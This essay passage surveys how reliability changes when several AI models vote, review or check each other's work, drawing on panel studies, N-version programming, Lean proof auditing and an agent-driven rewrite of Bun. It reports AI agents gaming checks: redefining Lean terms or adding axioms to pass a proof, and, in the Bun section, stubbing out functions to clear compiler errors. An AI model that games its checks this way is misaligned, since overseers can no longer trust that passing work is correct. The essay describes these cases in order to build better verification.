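In the most extreme case, Zhang asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately, from February to November 2026, whether to buy or sell large US-listed stocks. A call counted as right if the price moved in the predicted direction over roughly the next month. On the 177 occasions when all three made a call and the outcome was known, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so their three votes were worth 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 60.1% for a single model. Three independent models would have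 reached 64.9%.

When there are only two possible answers and models nearly always give the same one, if one model is wrong, the others nearly always are too. In calm markets, 97% of the joint calls were unanimous recommendations to buy. The correlation also includes bad luck, because an unforeseeable price drop makes every model that recommended buying wrong at once. The second and third opinions added nothing here, but the result doesn't show that the models misjudged each stock in the same way. They did all lean toward buying, since Claude recommended selling in only 1.8% of its calls and Gemini in 8.5%.

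### Panels do beat their average member

Supporters of panels can argue that it is unfair to compare them with their best member. As Kohli points out, earlier work in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, which they usually outperform. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below their joint verdict. The 15 models in the Colombian test averaged 74.6%, almost ten points below their joint verdict. Only the trading panel did no better than its average member.

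The vote is useful to a designer who cannot tell which model is best. Only four of the 15 models beat it on questions of Colombian law, so a model chosen at random would usually do worse. However, the vote costs 15 times as much as asking one model.

The argument is much weaker once the designer has some questions with known answers. In Kohli's data, a few hundred such questions were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number of votes, and they would also give a fair idea of which model to use alone. On the 305 Colombian questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over every other model was statistically significant.

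### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem forty years ago with N-version programming. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss their work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

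Across a million further tests, six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some faults were slips, such as a function call in one program that contained y[i] where it needed y[j]. Others came from misconceptions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

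Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may explain part of this. Compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than common misunderstandings, so the errors that survive are more often shared. If so, a group of agents that tests its work before voting will make fewer errors, but voting will be unable to remove a larger share of those that remain.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The main cause was a geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the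 circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one sometimes contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so a designer who had picked one of those would have gained nothing from adding two more. When two of the three programs contained the same geometric mistake, their wrong answer won the vote.

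### Questions that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written independently can fail on the same inputs simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would get input x wrong. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

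average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability e², where e is the average error rate. Separately written programs fail independently only if the variance of θ is zero, which requires every input to be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee consider this unlikely in practice. The correlation φ in the formula for effective votes equals the variance of θ divided by e(1 − e).

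Suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard and the programs fail independently, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000. If instead no program fails on 98% of inputs and each has an even chance of failing on the other 2%, the error rate is still 1%, but two programs fail together on one input in 200. The correlation between their failures, φ, is then about 0.49, and a vote among any number of such programs is worth no more than a vote among about two independent ones.

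Shared mistakes can greatly increase the number of voters needed for a given reliability. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with an assumed spread of difficulty across inputs, in which each program fails on two of every 10,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would bring failures below one in a billion, but with the assumed spread it takes 17. On inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely. A group can therefore have a best size, beyond which adding programs causes more failures on those inputs than it prevents on others.

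This theory also suggests that Kohli's result may understate the effect of difficulty. Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. Some items may be easy for people and hard for every current model, and these would produce the same correlation without any further connection between the models.

### Slips differ between samples, misconceptions do not

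Whether votes fail together evidently depends more on the kind of error than on the number of companies behind the models. MAKER completed a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi using votes from one small model, and the votes on a step seldom failed together, whereas nine models from seven companies often did.

MAKER's instructions contained the whole procedure, so the model had little to misunderstand. Its errors were mostly slips, which occurred at different steps in different samples. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ was low and nearly the same for almost every step. Step 10,241 was a rare exception and needed 18 rounds of voting.

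The judges had to decide what counts as a contradiction without a procedure to follow, and they seem to have drawn the line in similar places. On about half of the items that all nine missed, the typical error was to report a contradiction, although contradiction was the right answer for only a sixth of all items. A model with that tendency will probably repeat the error when asked again. Kohli found that rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the replies left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered that number to 1.94, and accuracy fell to 69.2%.

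Before adding extra votes, a designer can run one agent repeatedly on the same questions. If it keeps getting the same ones wrong, the extra votes have to come from something that works differently.

### Different models, languages and prompts

The most direct test of diversity as a remedy again comes from programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They then formed groups of three and five programs and measured each kind of group's improvement as a share of what independent errors would allow.

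Groups of five programs from a single model achieved 24% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Mixing languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, while mixing prompts raised it only from 42% to 44%. One of the prompts asked for unconventional solutions, so telling agents to think differently seems to do little.

However, groups of five from one model were more reliable than mixed groups, scoring 0.94 compared with 0.91. Strong models probably supplied more of the single-model groups, because Nogueira and colleagues had first discarded programs that failed basic tests. A mixed group gains more from voting but may start with weaker members, so adding a poor model for variety can make the group less reliable.

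Models from different companies can also make the same errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. Keeping only the best judge from each company left seven judges, which together were worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel was worth. By contrast, Patel and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.08 between model families in the Six Sigma Agent. These numbers depend on the task, so a designer cannot safely reuse one from another system.

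Findings also conflict on whether stronger models make more similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) describes a study of more than 350 models in which the largest and most accurate models made the most correlated errors. When two models in that study both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

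It makes more sense to choose partners by measuring how correlated their errors are. Among Kohli's judges, this correlation ranged from 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the formula, the first pair is worth 1.7 votes and the second 1.25. Correlations may also rise on the inputs where a second vote is most needed. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, programs failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed, than on typical ones.

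### Different evidence and methods

Agents that answer from memory can share the same false memory, even if different companies trained them. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, therefore recommends adding checks that work in another way, such as human review or fixed rules. A program could expose the shared mistake about circles by searching numerically for a smaller circle that still contains the three points, without relying on anyone's understanding of the geometry. For the Colombian questions, one agent that looked up the missing resolution would help more than several that guessed at its contents.

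This advice follows from the theory, but the panel studies did not test it. Kohli's judges all worked from the same text, and Manrique and colleagues' models all from memory, so neither study can show how much different evidence would have lowered the correlation. Different methods can also share a source of error. Two agents that search the web separately may find the same false page, and two programs with different algorithms may both follow a mistake in the specification.

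### Auditing the point where reasoning diverges

Sometimes the right answer loses the vote because too few agents gave it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a method that tries to recover such answers by examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their conclusions. A program splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing. This produces a tree in which agents share a path until they disagree, then follow separate branches.

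A language model called the auditor starts at the root. At each split it reads the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the branch with better support. In one example, the agents were working out a pizza order. On one branch they mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and on another they added a person named Kate who wasn't in the problem. Both errors were easier to see at the split than in the final answers.

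The auditor can also see how many agents took each branch, which may bias it toward the more popular branch. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect branches in which the more popular branch was sometimes incorrect.

Across four multi-agent systems and four sets of questions, AgentAuditor was about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it found the right answer in 65% of the cases where a minority had it and the majority was wrong. An ordinary AI judge that read the agents' full answers did so in 7%. AgentAuditor also used an average of 973 tokens per question, against the judge's 1,762, because it read only the passages around each point where the agents diverged.

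The auditor also overturned 2.7% of the correct majorities on GSM8K. At these rates, it beats majority voting only if there is more than one recoverable minority answer for every 24 questions the majority gets right. Such answers may be rare among stronger agents. With Qwen-7B, the strongest model tested on GSM8K, majority voting already reached 92% to 94%, and the auditor added less than one percentage point. All the agents in these tests ran on models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the gain for current frontier models is unknown.

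The method also examines only the steps where agents disagree. If every agent mistakes the circle through three points for the smallest circle that contains them, the tree doesn't branch at that step, so the auditor never checks it.

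## What a separate checker can and cannot catch

Unlike AgentAuditor, a separate checker can find a mistake that every agent makes and can judge a single agent's work. Dividing the job between a producer and a checker helps most when judging an answer is easier than finding one.

A Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find. Filling in the grid can take a long search, but checking it only requires confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. Answers to factual questions are rarely easier to check than to find. To confirm the melting point of an obscure compound, a checker has to know it or look it up, just like the agent that gave the answer.

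In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 open models to estimate the benefit of checking on nine sets of problems. The estimated benefit was largest for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. It was smaller for general knowledge and science questions, and for matrix multiplication, where the models in effect had to repeat the whole calculation. A program can test a matrix product much faster by multiplying both sides by a random vector, so the difficulty of a check depends on the method as well as the task.

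### Tests, evidence and reading

The most dependable checkers are usually programs with a fixed criterion, such as a set of tests or the Lean proof checker. They don't share a model's misconceptions, and a confident explanation has no effect on them. However, they check only what somebody wrote into the criterion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a task that asked for a function returning only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed, because the tests contained only whole numbers.

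A checker can also be a model that consults the evidence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a checker for agents that operate a computer. It can read but not change the files and websites that the agent worked on, so the system can run several checks on the same machine without resetting it. Tools can also help a system choose among several attempts. *T1* (2025) proves, for a simplified case with two equally likely answers, that the choice becomes more accurate as the checker gets better at recognising wrong answers. Whether a particular tool improves the checker has to be tested.

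A model that only reads the answer ranks last of the three kinds of checker. It can spot a contradiction or an arithmetic error, but it cannot discover that an agent never saved the file it claims to have saved. This ranking is a rule of thumb, since none of these studies compares all three kinds on the same work, and a careful reader may well catch more than tests that cover little.

### The accuracy of accepted work

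Take again a producer whose work is 80% right and a checker that wrongly rejects 10% of the good work, but let the checker catch 70% of the errors instead of 75%. Out of 100 pieces, it now accepts 6 wrong ones along with the 72 right ones, so accepted work is 92.3% right. The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of right work accepted / share of wrong work accepted)

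The odds that a piece is right start at 4 to 1. The checker accepts 90% of right work and 30% of wrong work, so its acceptance triples the odds to 12 to 1, a 92.3% chance that the piece is right. If a second checker with the same error rates and independent errors also accepts the piece, the odds triple again to 36 to 1, or 97.3%, but only about 67 pieces in 100 pass both checkers.

A second checker that makes the same decisions as the first adds nothing. If it misses the same errors but makes its own false rejections, accuracy falls slightly, to 91.5%, because the same six wrong pieces pass and fewer right ones do.

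Adding checkers can also do harm when a majority decides. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that this happens on any task where the extra verdicts raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Asking more judges lowered the accuracy that accepted answers could reach on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

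### Retrying until something passes

When a checker rejects an attempt, the producer can try again. If the checker never accepts wrong work, retrying can only help, but otherwise each new attempt also adds a chance that the checker will accept something wrong.

Take hard items on which only 10% of attempts are right, and keep the same checker. The odds are 1 to 9 before the check and 1 to 3 after it, so only 25% of accepted answers are right. Retrying makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't change those odds. Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts as

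(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, here 9%, and s is the chance that an attempt is accepted at all, here 36%. As N grows, the result approaches a/s, which is the 25%.

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is right | System delivers a right answer | System delivers a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 27% |
| 5 | 41% | 22% | 67% |
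| 10 | 65% | 24.7% | 74% |
| 20 | 88% | 25.0% | 75% |

Stroebl and colleagues set out this limit in 2024. They had models write many solutions to short programming tasks, used each task's ordinary tests as the checker, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, so several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many times they tried.

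They also found that the share of wrong programs among accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. Although each attempt is independent of the last, easy tasks pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where false accepts are more likely. To illustrate, suppose the 80% producer from the earlier example is right 90% of the time on seven tasks in eight and 10% of the time on the eighth, which still averages 80%.

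| Out of 100 tasks | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 72 | 6 | 22 | 92.3% |
| Retry until one passes | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 87.5% |

Retrying adds 15.5 right answers and 6.5 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero, so it was better not to use the model.

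Lu and colleagues use the accuracy of accepted answers to estimate the accuracy that unlimited retrying would achieve. Across 144 pairs of models, this estimate tracked the real gains from up to ten attempts. The estimate is exact for a single task but can be too high for a mixed set of tasks. In this example, it would be 92.3%, while retrying achieves 87.5%.

Iyengar updates the 2024 result with 26 models and six kinds of checker, including AI judges and tests. On three sets of programming problems, checkers passed a larger share of the wrong programs when a more capable model had written them. A more capable producer makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to catch. Error rates measured for a checker on one producer's work may therefore be too low for the work of a more capable producer.

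### Several checks on every attempt

A designer can combine retrying with repeated checks. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, call this Repeated Checking with Regeneration. A model proposes an answer, n checkers vote on it separately, and the system accepts it if at least k approve. Otherwise the model starts again. Let b be the share of bad answers, and let G and B be the chances that a good and a bad answer receive k approvals. Then

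failure rate = bB / (bB + (1 − b)G)

average cost = (1 + nc) / (bB + (1 − b)G)

where c is the price of one check and the price of producing one answer is 1.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong 62% of the time. Copies of the same model, which saw only the problem and the final answer, approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers per attempt, the failure rate fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In another test, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 revealed a password in 22% of its replies to one attack, and six checkers per reply reduced this to 3.2%.

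Watts and Sokol write that an answer needed four approvals out of six, but their predictions match the formula only for a threshold of three. The share of attempts that the system accepted in the mathematics test, 42%, also matches only for three. With a threshold of four, the formula predicts a failure rate below 4% instead of about 15%, so a designer who copies this set-up should recalculate.

They also estimate that spending about 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer would cut failures in the mathematics test to one in a trillion. A sample of 1,000 accepted answers to one problem is far too small to support that estimate. The estimate also depends on some good answer winning approval more often than every bad one, which may not happen on tasks like those in MATH-500, where many wrong answers were approved by most of the judges.

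### Checking one's own work

A model can review its work in the same conversation, with its earlier reasoning still in context. It can also review the work in a fresh context, as a new agent that sees the result but not how it came about. Or a different model can do the review.

Models notice many of their own errors. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) asked models to reconsider their answers. On a set of questions with objective answers, they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but on a subjective rating task the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Even on the objective questions, accuracy did not rise, because the models did not reliably replace wrong answers with right ones.

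Earlier evidence gave reason to expect a large benefit from a fresh context. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output, although they corrected identical mistakes that came from outside. Tsui reported an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot. However, these models had no reasoning training, and Song later measured a much smaller benefit.

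*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer found with the share of its reports that were correct. Claude scored 27.1% in the same conversation and 28.6% in a fresh context, and the best different model, GPT-5.4, scored 32.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. A second round of review in the same conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh context.

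Two reviews found more errors when they came from different models. A review by Claude in a fresh context and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% on nearly the same material, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because many of its fresh reviews were in English and the scoring program looked for words from the Korean descriptions of the errors. Song also treats the records of Claude's reviews as unverified, because no raw output survives.

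The best reviewer depended on the material. Claude in a fresh context scored highest at reviewing programs, but on tutorials every set-up with a different model beat every set-up with Claude. The models other than Claude also raised false alarms of their own, about 9% of which seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge. In most of those cases, the model wrongly claimed that a feature or tool did not exist.

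Lu and colleagues found clearer differences. Their checkers saw only the problem and the answer, so even a model that checked itself did so in a fresh context. Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and checking by a model from another family gave the largest. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the producer's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Self-checking may have helped less partly because newer models already check themselves as they work. The Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers and the DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

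### What happens after a rejection

The choice of checker also depends on what the system does with rejected work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it solved 52 correctly. Three reviewers then judged the same solutions. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite received the criticism and revised the solution once.

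| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, called afresh | 85% | 35% | 83% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 71% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 53% | 52% |

If the system had discarded rejected answers, the same model would have been the better filter, since 34 of the 41 answers it accepted were right, compared with 51 of 72 for gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b did better after revision, because 12 of its 28 rejections led to a correct answer, compared with only nine of the same model's 59. The same model had also rejected 18 right answers. The producer changed three of these, all to wrong ones, and the damage stayed small only because it repeated its original answer in the other 15 cases.

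With 100 problems, the difference between 58% and 64% could be due to chance. The system also counted unreadable reviews as acceptances, and 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b were unreadable, so this reviewer may be better at finding errors than the table suggests. Tanveer's same-model reviewer was too strict with its own work, whereas Lu and colleagues found self-checkers too lenient, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule about whether models are too strict or too lenient with themselves. In all three studies, though, having a model check its own work brought little measurable improvement.

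### What a fresh context removes and loses

A reviewer with a fresh context doesn't inherit the producer's assumptions. If the producer decided early on that all prices include tax, a reviewer in the same conversation may treat this as settled, while a new reviewer has to ask where it came from. But the new reviewer also doesn't know what the user asked for or why the producer made an unusual choice, so it may overlook a missing feature or report a deliberate choice as an error.

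In Song's experiment, withholding the original request from the different-model reviewers did little harm, changing their scores by between −0.2 and +3.0 points. The material was short, and the purpose of a single function or a tutorial is usually clear from reading it. In a large project, a reviewer would probably need the request more. It makes sense to give the reviewer the task and the evidence, but not the producer's reasoning.

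### What Lean certifies

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, not whether that statement means what its author intended. An agent can therefore pass the check by changing the statement.

Lwin (2026) gives an example in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*. In Lean's mathematical library, IsGreatest means that an element belongs to a set and that nothing in the set is larger. If an agent redefines it to mean only that the element belongs to the set, a theorem stating that 7 is the greatest element looks the same as before, but the agent can prove it just by showing that 7 is in the set. An agent could also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and derive the theorem from it.

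Lwin's system guards against both. A program compares the statement with the original, checks for redefined terms and lists every axiom the proof depends on. The strict version of this audit allows only three standard axioms. A reviewing agent with a fresh context then receives the task and the proof, but not the producer's transcript. It recompiles the proof and checks for weakened statements, unsupported assumptions and circular arguments. The system accepts the proof only if the program and the reviewer both approved the same file, which it confirms with a digital fingerprint.

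On PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, the reviewer approved 662 proofs in the first round and the other ten in the second. Review made up about a quarter of the average cost of $4.72 per problem. On 100 software verification tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved 93 without the system and 100 with it under the benchmark's rules. Only 88 of the 100 also passed the strict audit, because the surrounding projects can contain unproved lemmas or extra axioms. The system added search tools and retries as well as a reviewer, so the improvement doesn't show what the reviewer alone contributed.

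A program can compare the statements without a reviewing model. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that uses a tool called Comparator. Comparator rebuilds the original statements in a fresh project and confirms that they, and every definition they use, are unchanged. It allows the same three axioms, then reruns the proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each step. The service proved 1,896 of 2,012 benchmark entries under these rules.

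An unchanged statement can still be wrong. EUREKA's agents also disproved 12 of the benchmark statements, one of which lacked a condition that its theorem needed. They could do this because the errors made the statements false. If an error instead makes a statement too weak, Lean accepts the proof without revealing the problem. A person or model that knows the theorem's purpose has to read the statement to find the error. In the Fermat project, the researchers supplied the statements to prove, so the agents did not have to judge whether these expressed the right theorem.

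### A rewrite of half a million lines

Most software has no formal statement to prove, so its developers rely on compilers, tests and reviewers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents used all three. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, had 535,496 lines written in the programming language Zig. In May 2026, up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated it into Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it.

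One agent wrote each change, at least two others reviewed it in separate contexts, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found a bug in code that had compiled without errors and looked plausible. The code passed a piece of memory to a library for later use, then freed it immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

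The Rust compiler served as a second check. At one point it listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Some agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and others wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner then had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within hours.

The third check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million comparisons between expected and actual results. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as well as the Zig one. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

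Even so, the rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that worked before. Most of these regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, the Zig code updated a list inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent runs only in debugging versions. The released program therefore skipped the update, which broke automatic page reloading in some projects. The writer and the reviewers all ran on Claude, so they may all have assumed that matching lines do the same thing.

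Nobody can calculate a false accept rate from the 19 regressions, because the number of undiscovered faults is unknown. After the merge, the team added a different kind of check, a program that continuously feeds generated inputs to Bun's parsers and looks for failures. Its 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes, some of which may be for faults that the Zig version already had.

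## Turning several verdicts into one decision

A combining rule turns several verdicts into one decision. The Rust version of Bun had to pass a compiler, reviewing agents and a test suite before Sumner merged it. A less cautious project might have accepted code that passed most of its checks, or only one. With the same three checkers, one rule can let through 24 times as much wrong work as another.

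### Everyone must approve, or anyone may

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, each reviewer passes approved projects up to the next, and the organisation accepts a project only if every reviewer approves it, as when a request needs three signatures. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, and a single approval is enough, as when a founder tries one investor after another.

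Suppose each reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability p, independently of the others. A hierarchy of two reviewers accepts a project only if both approve it, which happens with probability p². A polyarchy of two rejects a project only if both reject it, so it accepts with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². For any p strictly between 0 and 1, p² is below p and 2p − p² is above it, whether the project is good or bad. Compared with a single reviewer, a hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones, and a polyarchy does the reverse.

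Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, add the rules in between. A committee of n members accepts a project if at least k of them approve, which has probability

P(accept) = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Setting k = n gives unanimity, and k = 1 gives approval by any one member.

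The table shows results for three independent checkers that each pass 90% of correct work and 30% of incorrect work. The last two columns are based on the earlier assumption that 80% of the pieces are correct.

| Rule | Right work passed | Wrong work passed | Accepted out of 100 pieces | Accuracy of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 90% | 30% | 72 right, 6 wrong | 92.3% |
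| All three approve | 72.9% | 2.7% | 58.3 right, 0.5 wrong | 99.1% |
| At least two approve | 97.2% | 21.6% | 77.8 right, 4.3 wrong | 94.7% |
| Any one approves | 99.9% | 65.7% | 79.9 right, 13.1 wrong | 85.9% |

A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single checker. Requiring unanimity removes nearly all the wrong work but also throws away more than a quarter of the right work. If any one approval is enough, the two extra checkers more than double the wrong work that gets through. These differences shrink as the checkers make more of the same errors, and vanish if the checkers always give the same verdict.

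### What each mistake costs

The best rule depends on how much harm a false accept does compared with a false reject. Sorting the same 100 pieces by number of approvals helps in choosing a rule.

| Approvals | Right pieces | Wrong pieces | Chance that such a piece is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.3 | 0.5 | 99.1% |
| 2 | 19.4 | 3.8 | 83.7% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 19.7% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 1.2% |

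Moving from majority to unanimity rejects the pieces with exactly two approvals. This loses 19.4 correct pieces and keeps out 3.8 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false accept does more than about 5.1 times the harm of a false reject. Moving from any-one approval to a majority loses 2.2 correct pieces and keeps out 8.8 wrong ones, which is worthwhile unless a false reject does more than about four times the harm of a false accept. Unanimity may be the right choice for an irreversible payment, while one approval may be enough for a list of possible security holes that an engineer will examine anyway.

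Sah and Stiglitz put the stakes into a single number:

β = (share of bad projects × loss from accepting one) / (share of good projects × gain from accepting one)

As before, these checkers reject 10% of right work and 70% of wrong work, so an approval triples the odds that a piece is right and a rejection divides them by 7. A piece with j approvals out of three is worth accepting if 3^j / 7^(3 − j) is greater than β. The designer should therefore require all three approvals when β is between 9/7 and 27, at least two when it is between 3/49 and 9/7, and at least one when it is between 1/343 and 3/49. Checking is pointless outside these ranges, because the designer should accept everything when β is below 1/343 and nothing when it is above 27.

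A majority vote can be much weaker evidence than it looks. Two approvals and one rejection multiply the odds that a piece is right by only 9/7, which raises the probability from 80% to 83.7%.

β also depends on the producer. On the hard items where only 10% of attempts are right, unanimity beats a majority unless a false reject is more than seven times as harmful as a false accept. Sah and Stiglitz prove the general point that a committee should require more approvals when the projects it receives are worse. A system that sends its easy and hard tasks through the same rule will probably be too strict with the easy ones or too lax with the hard ones.

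### Reviewing in sequence, and larger committees

A committee of three always does three reviews, while a hierarchy can stop at the first rejection and a polyarchy at the first approval. In the example, the hierarchy needs an average of 2.4 reviews per piece and the polyarchy 1.3, and each makes the same decisions as a committee that uses the corresponding rule. But reviewing in sequence takes longer. As Sah and Stiglitz point out, committee members can work simultaneously, while an accepted project in a hierarchy has to wait for every level in turn.

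Adding checkers can reduce both kinds of error if the required number of approvals also rises, but more slowly than the number of checkers. Nine independent checkers with the same error rates, six of whom must approve, would pass 99.2% of right work and 2.5% of wrong work. If all nine had to approve, they would pass only 39% of right work. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* gives general proofs of how to build reliable structures between the two extremes. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually not the best structure for an organisation.

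Sah and Stiglitz remark that an organisation could easily reach perfect decisions if reviews cost nothing. This holds only if reviewers' errors are independent. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes, so the figures for nine reviewers are much too optimistic for AI checkers.

### The launch of Challenger

NASA faced the same trade-off at every space shuttle launch. Launching an unsafe shuttle is a false accept, and holding back a safe one is a false reject that wastes money and time. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extends Martin Landau's work on redundancy in public administration to cover both kinds of error. It then applies the theory to NASA before and after the loss of Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. If only accidents count as failures, another required approval always looks like an improvement. Counting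 needless delays too gives an agency a reason to limit the number of approvals, and makes it possible to ask whether it has limited them too much.

The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, urged NASA to postpone it. They feared the cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. According to Motherboard, NASA manager Larry Mulloy replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the company had first advised against it.

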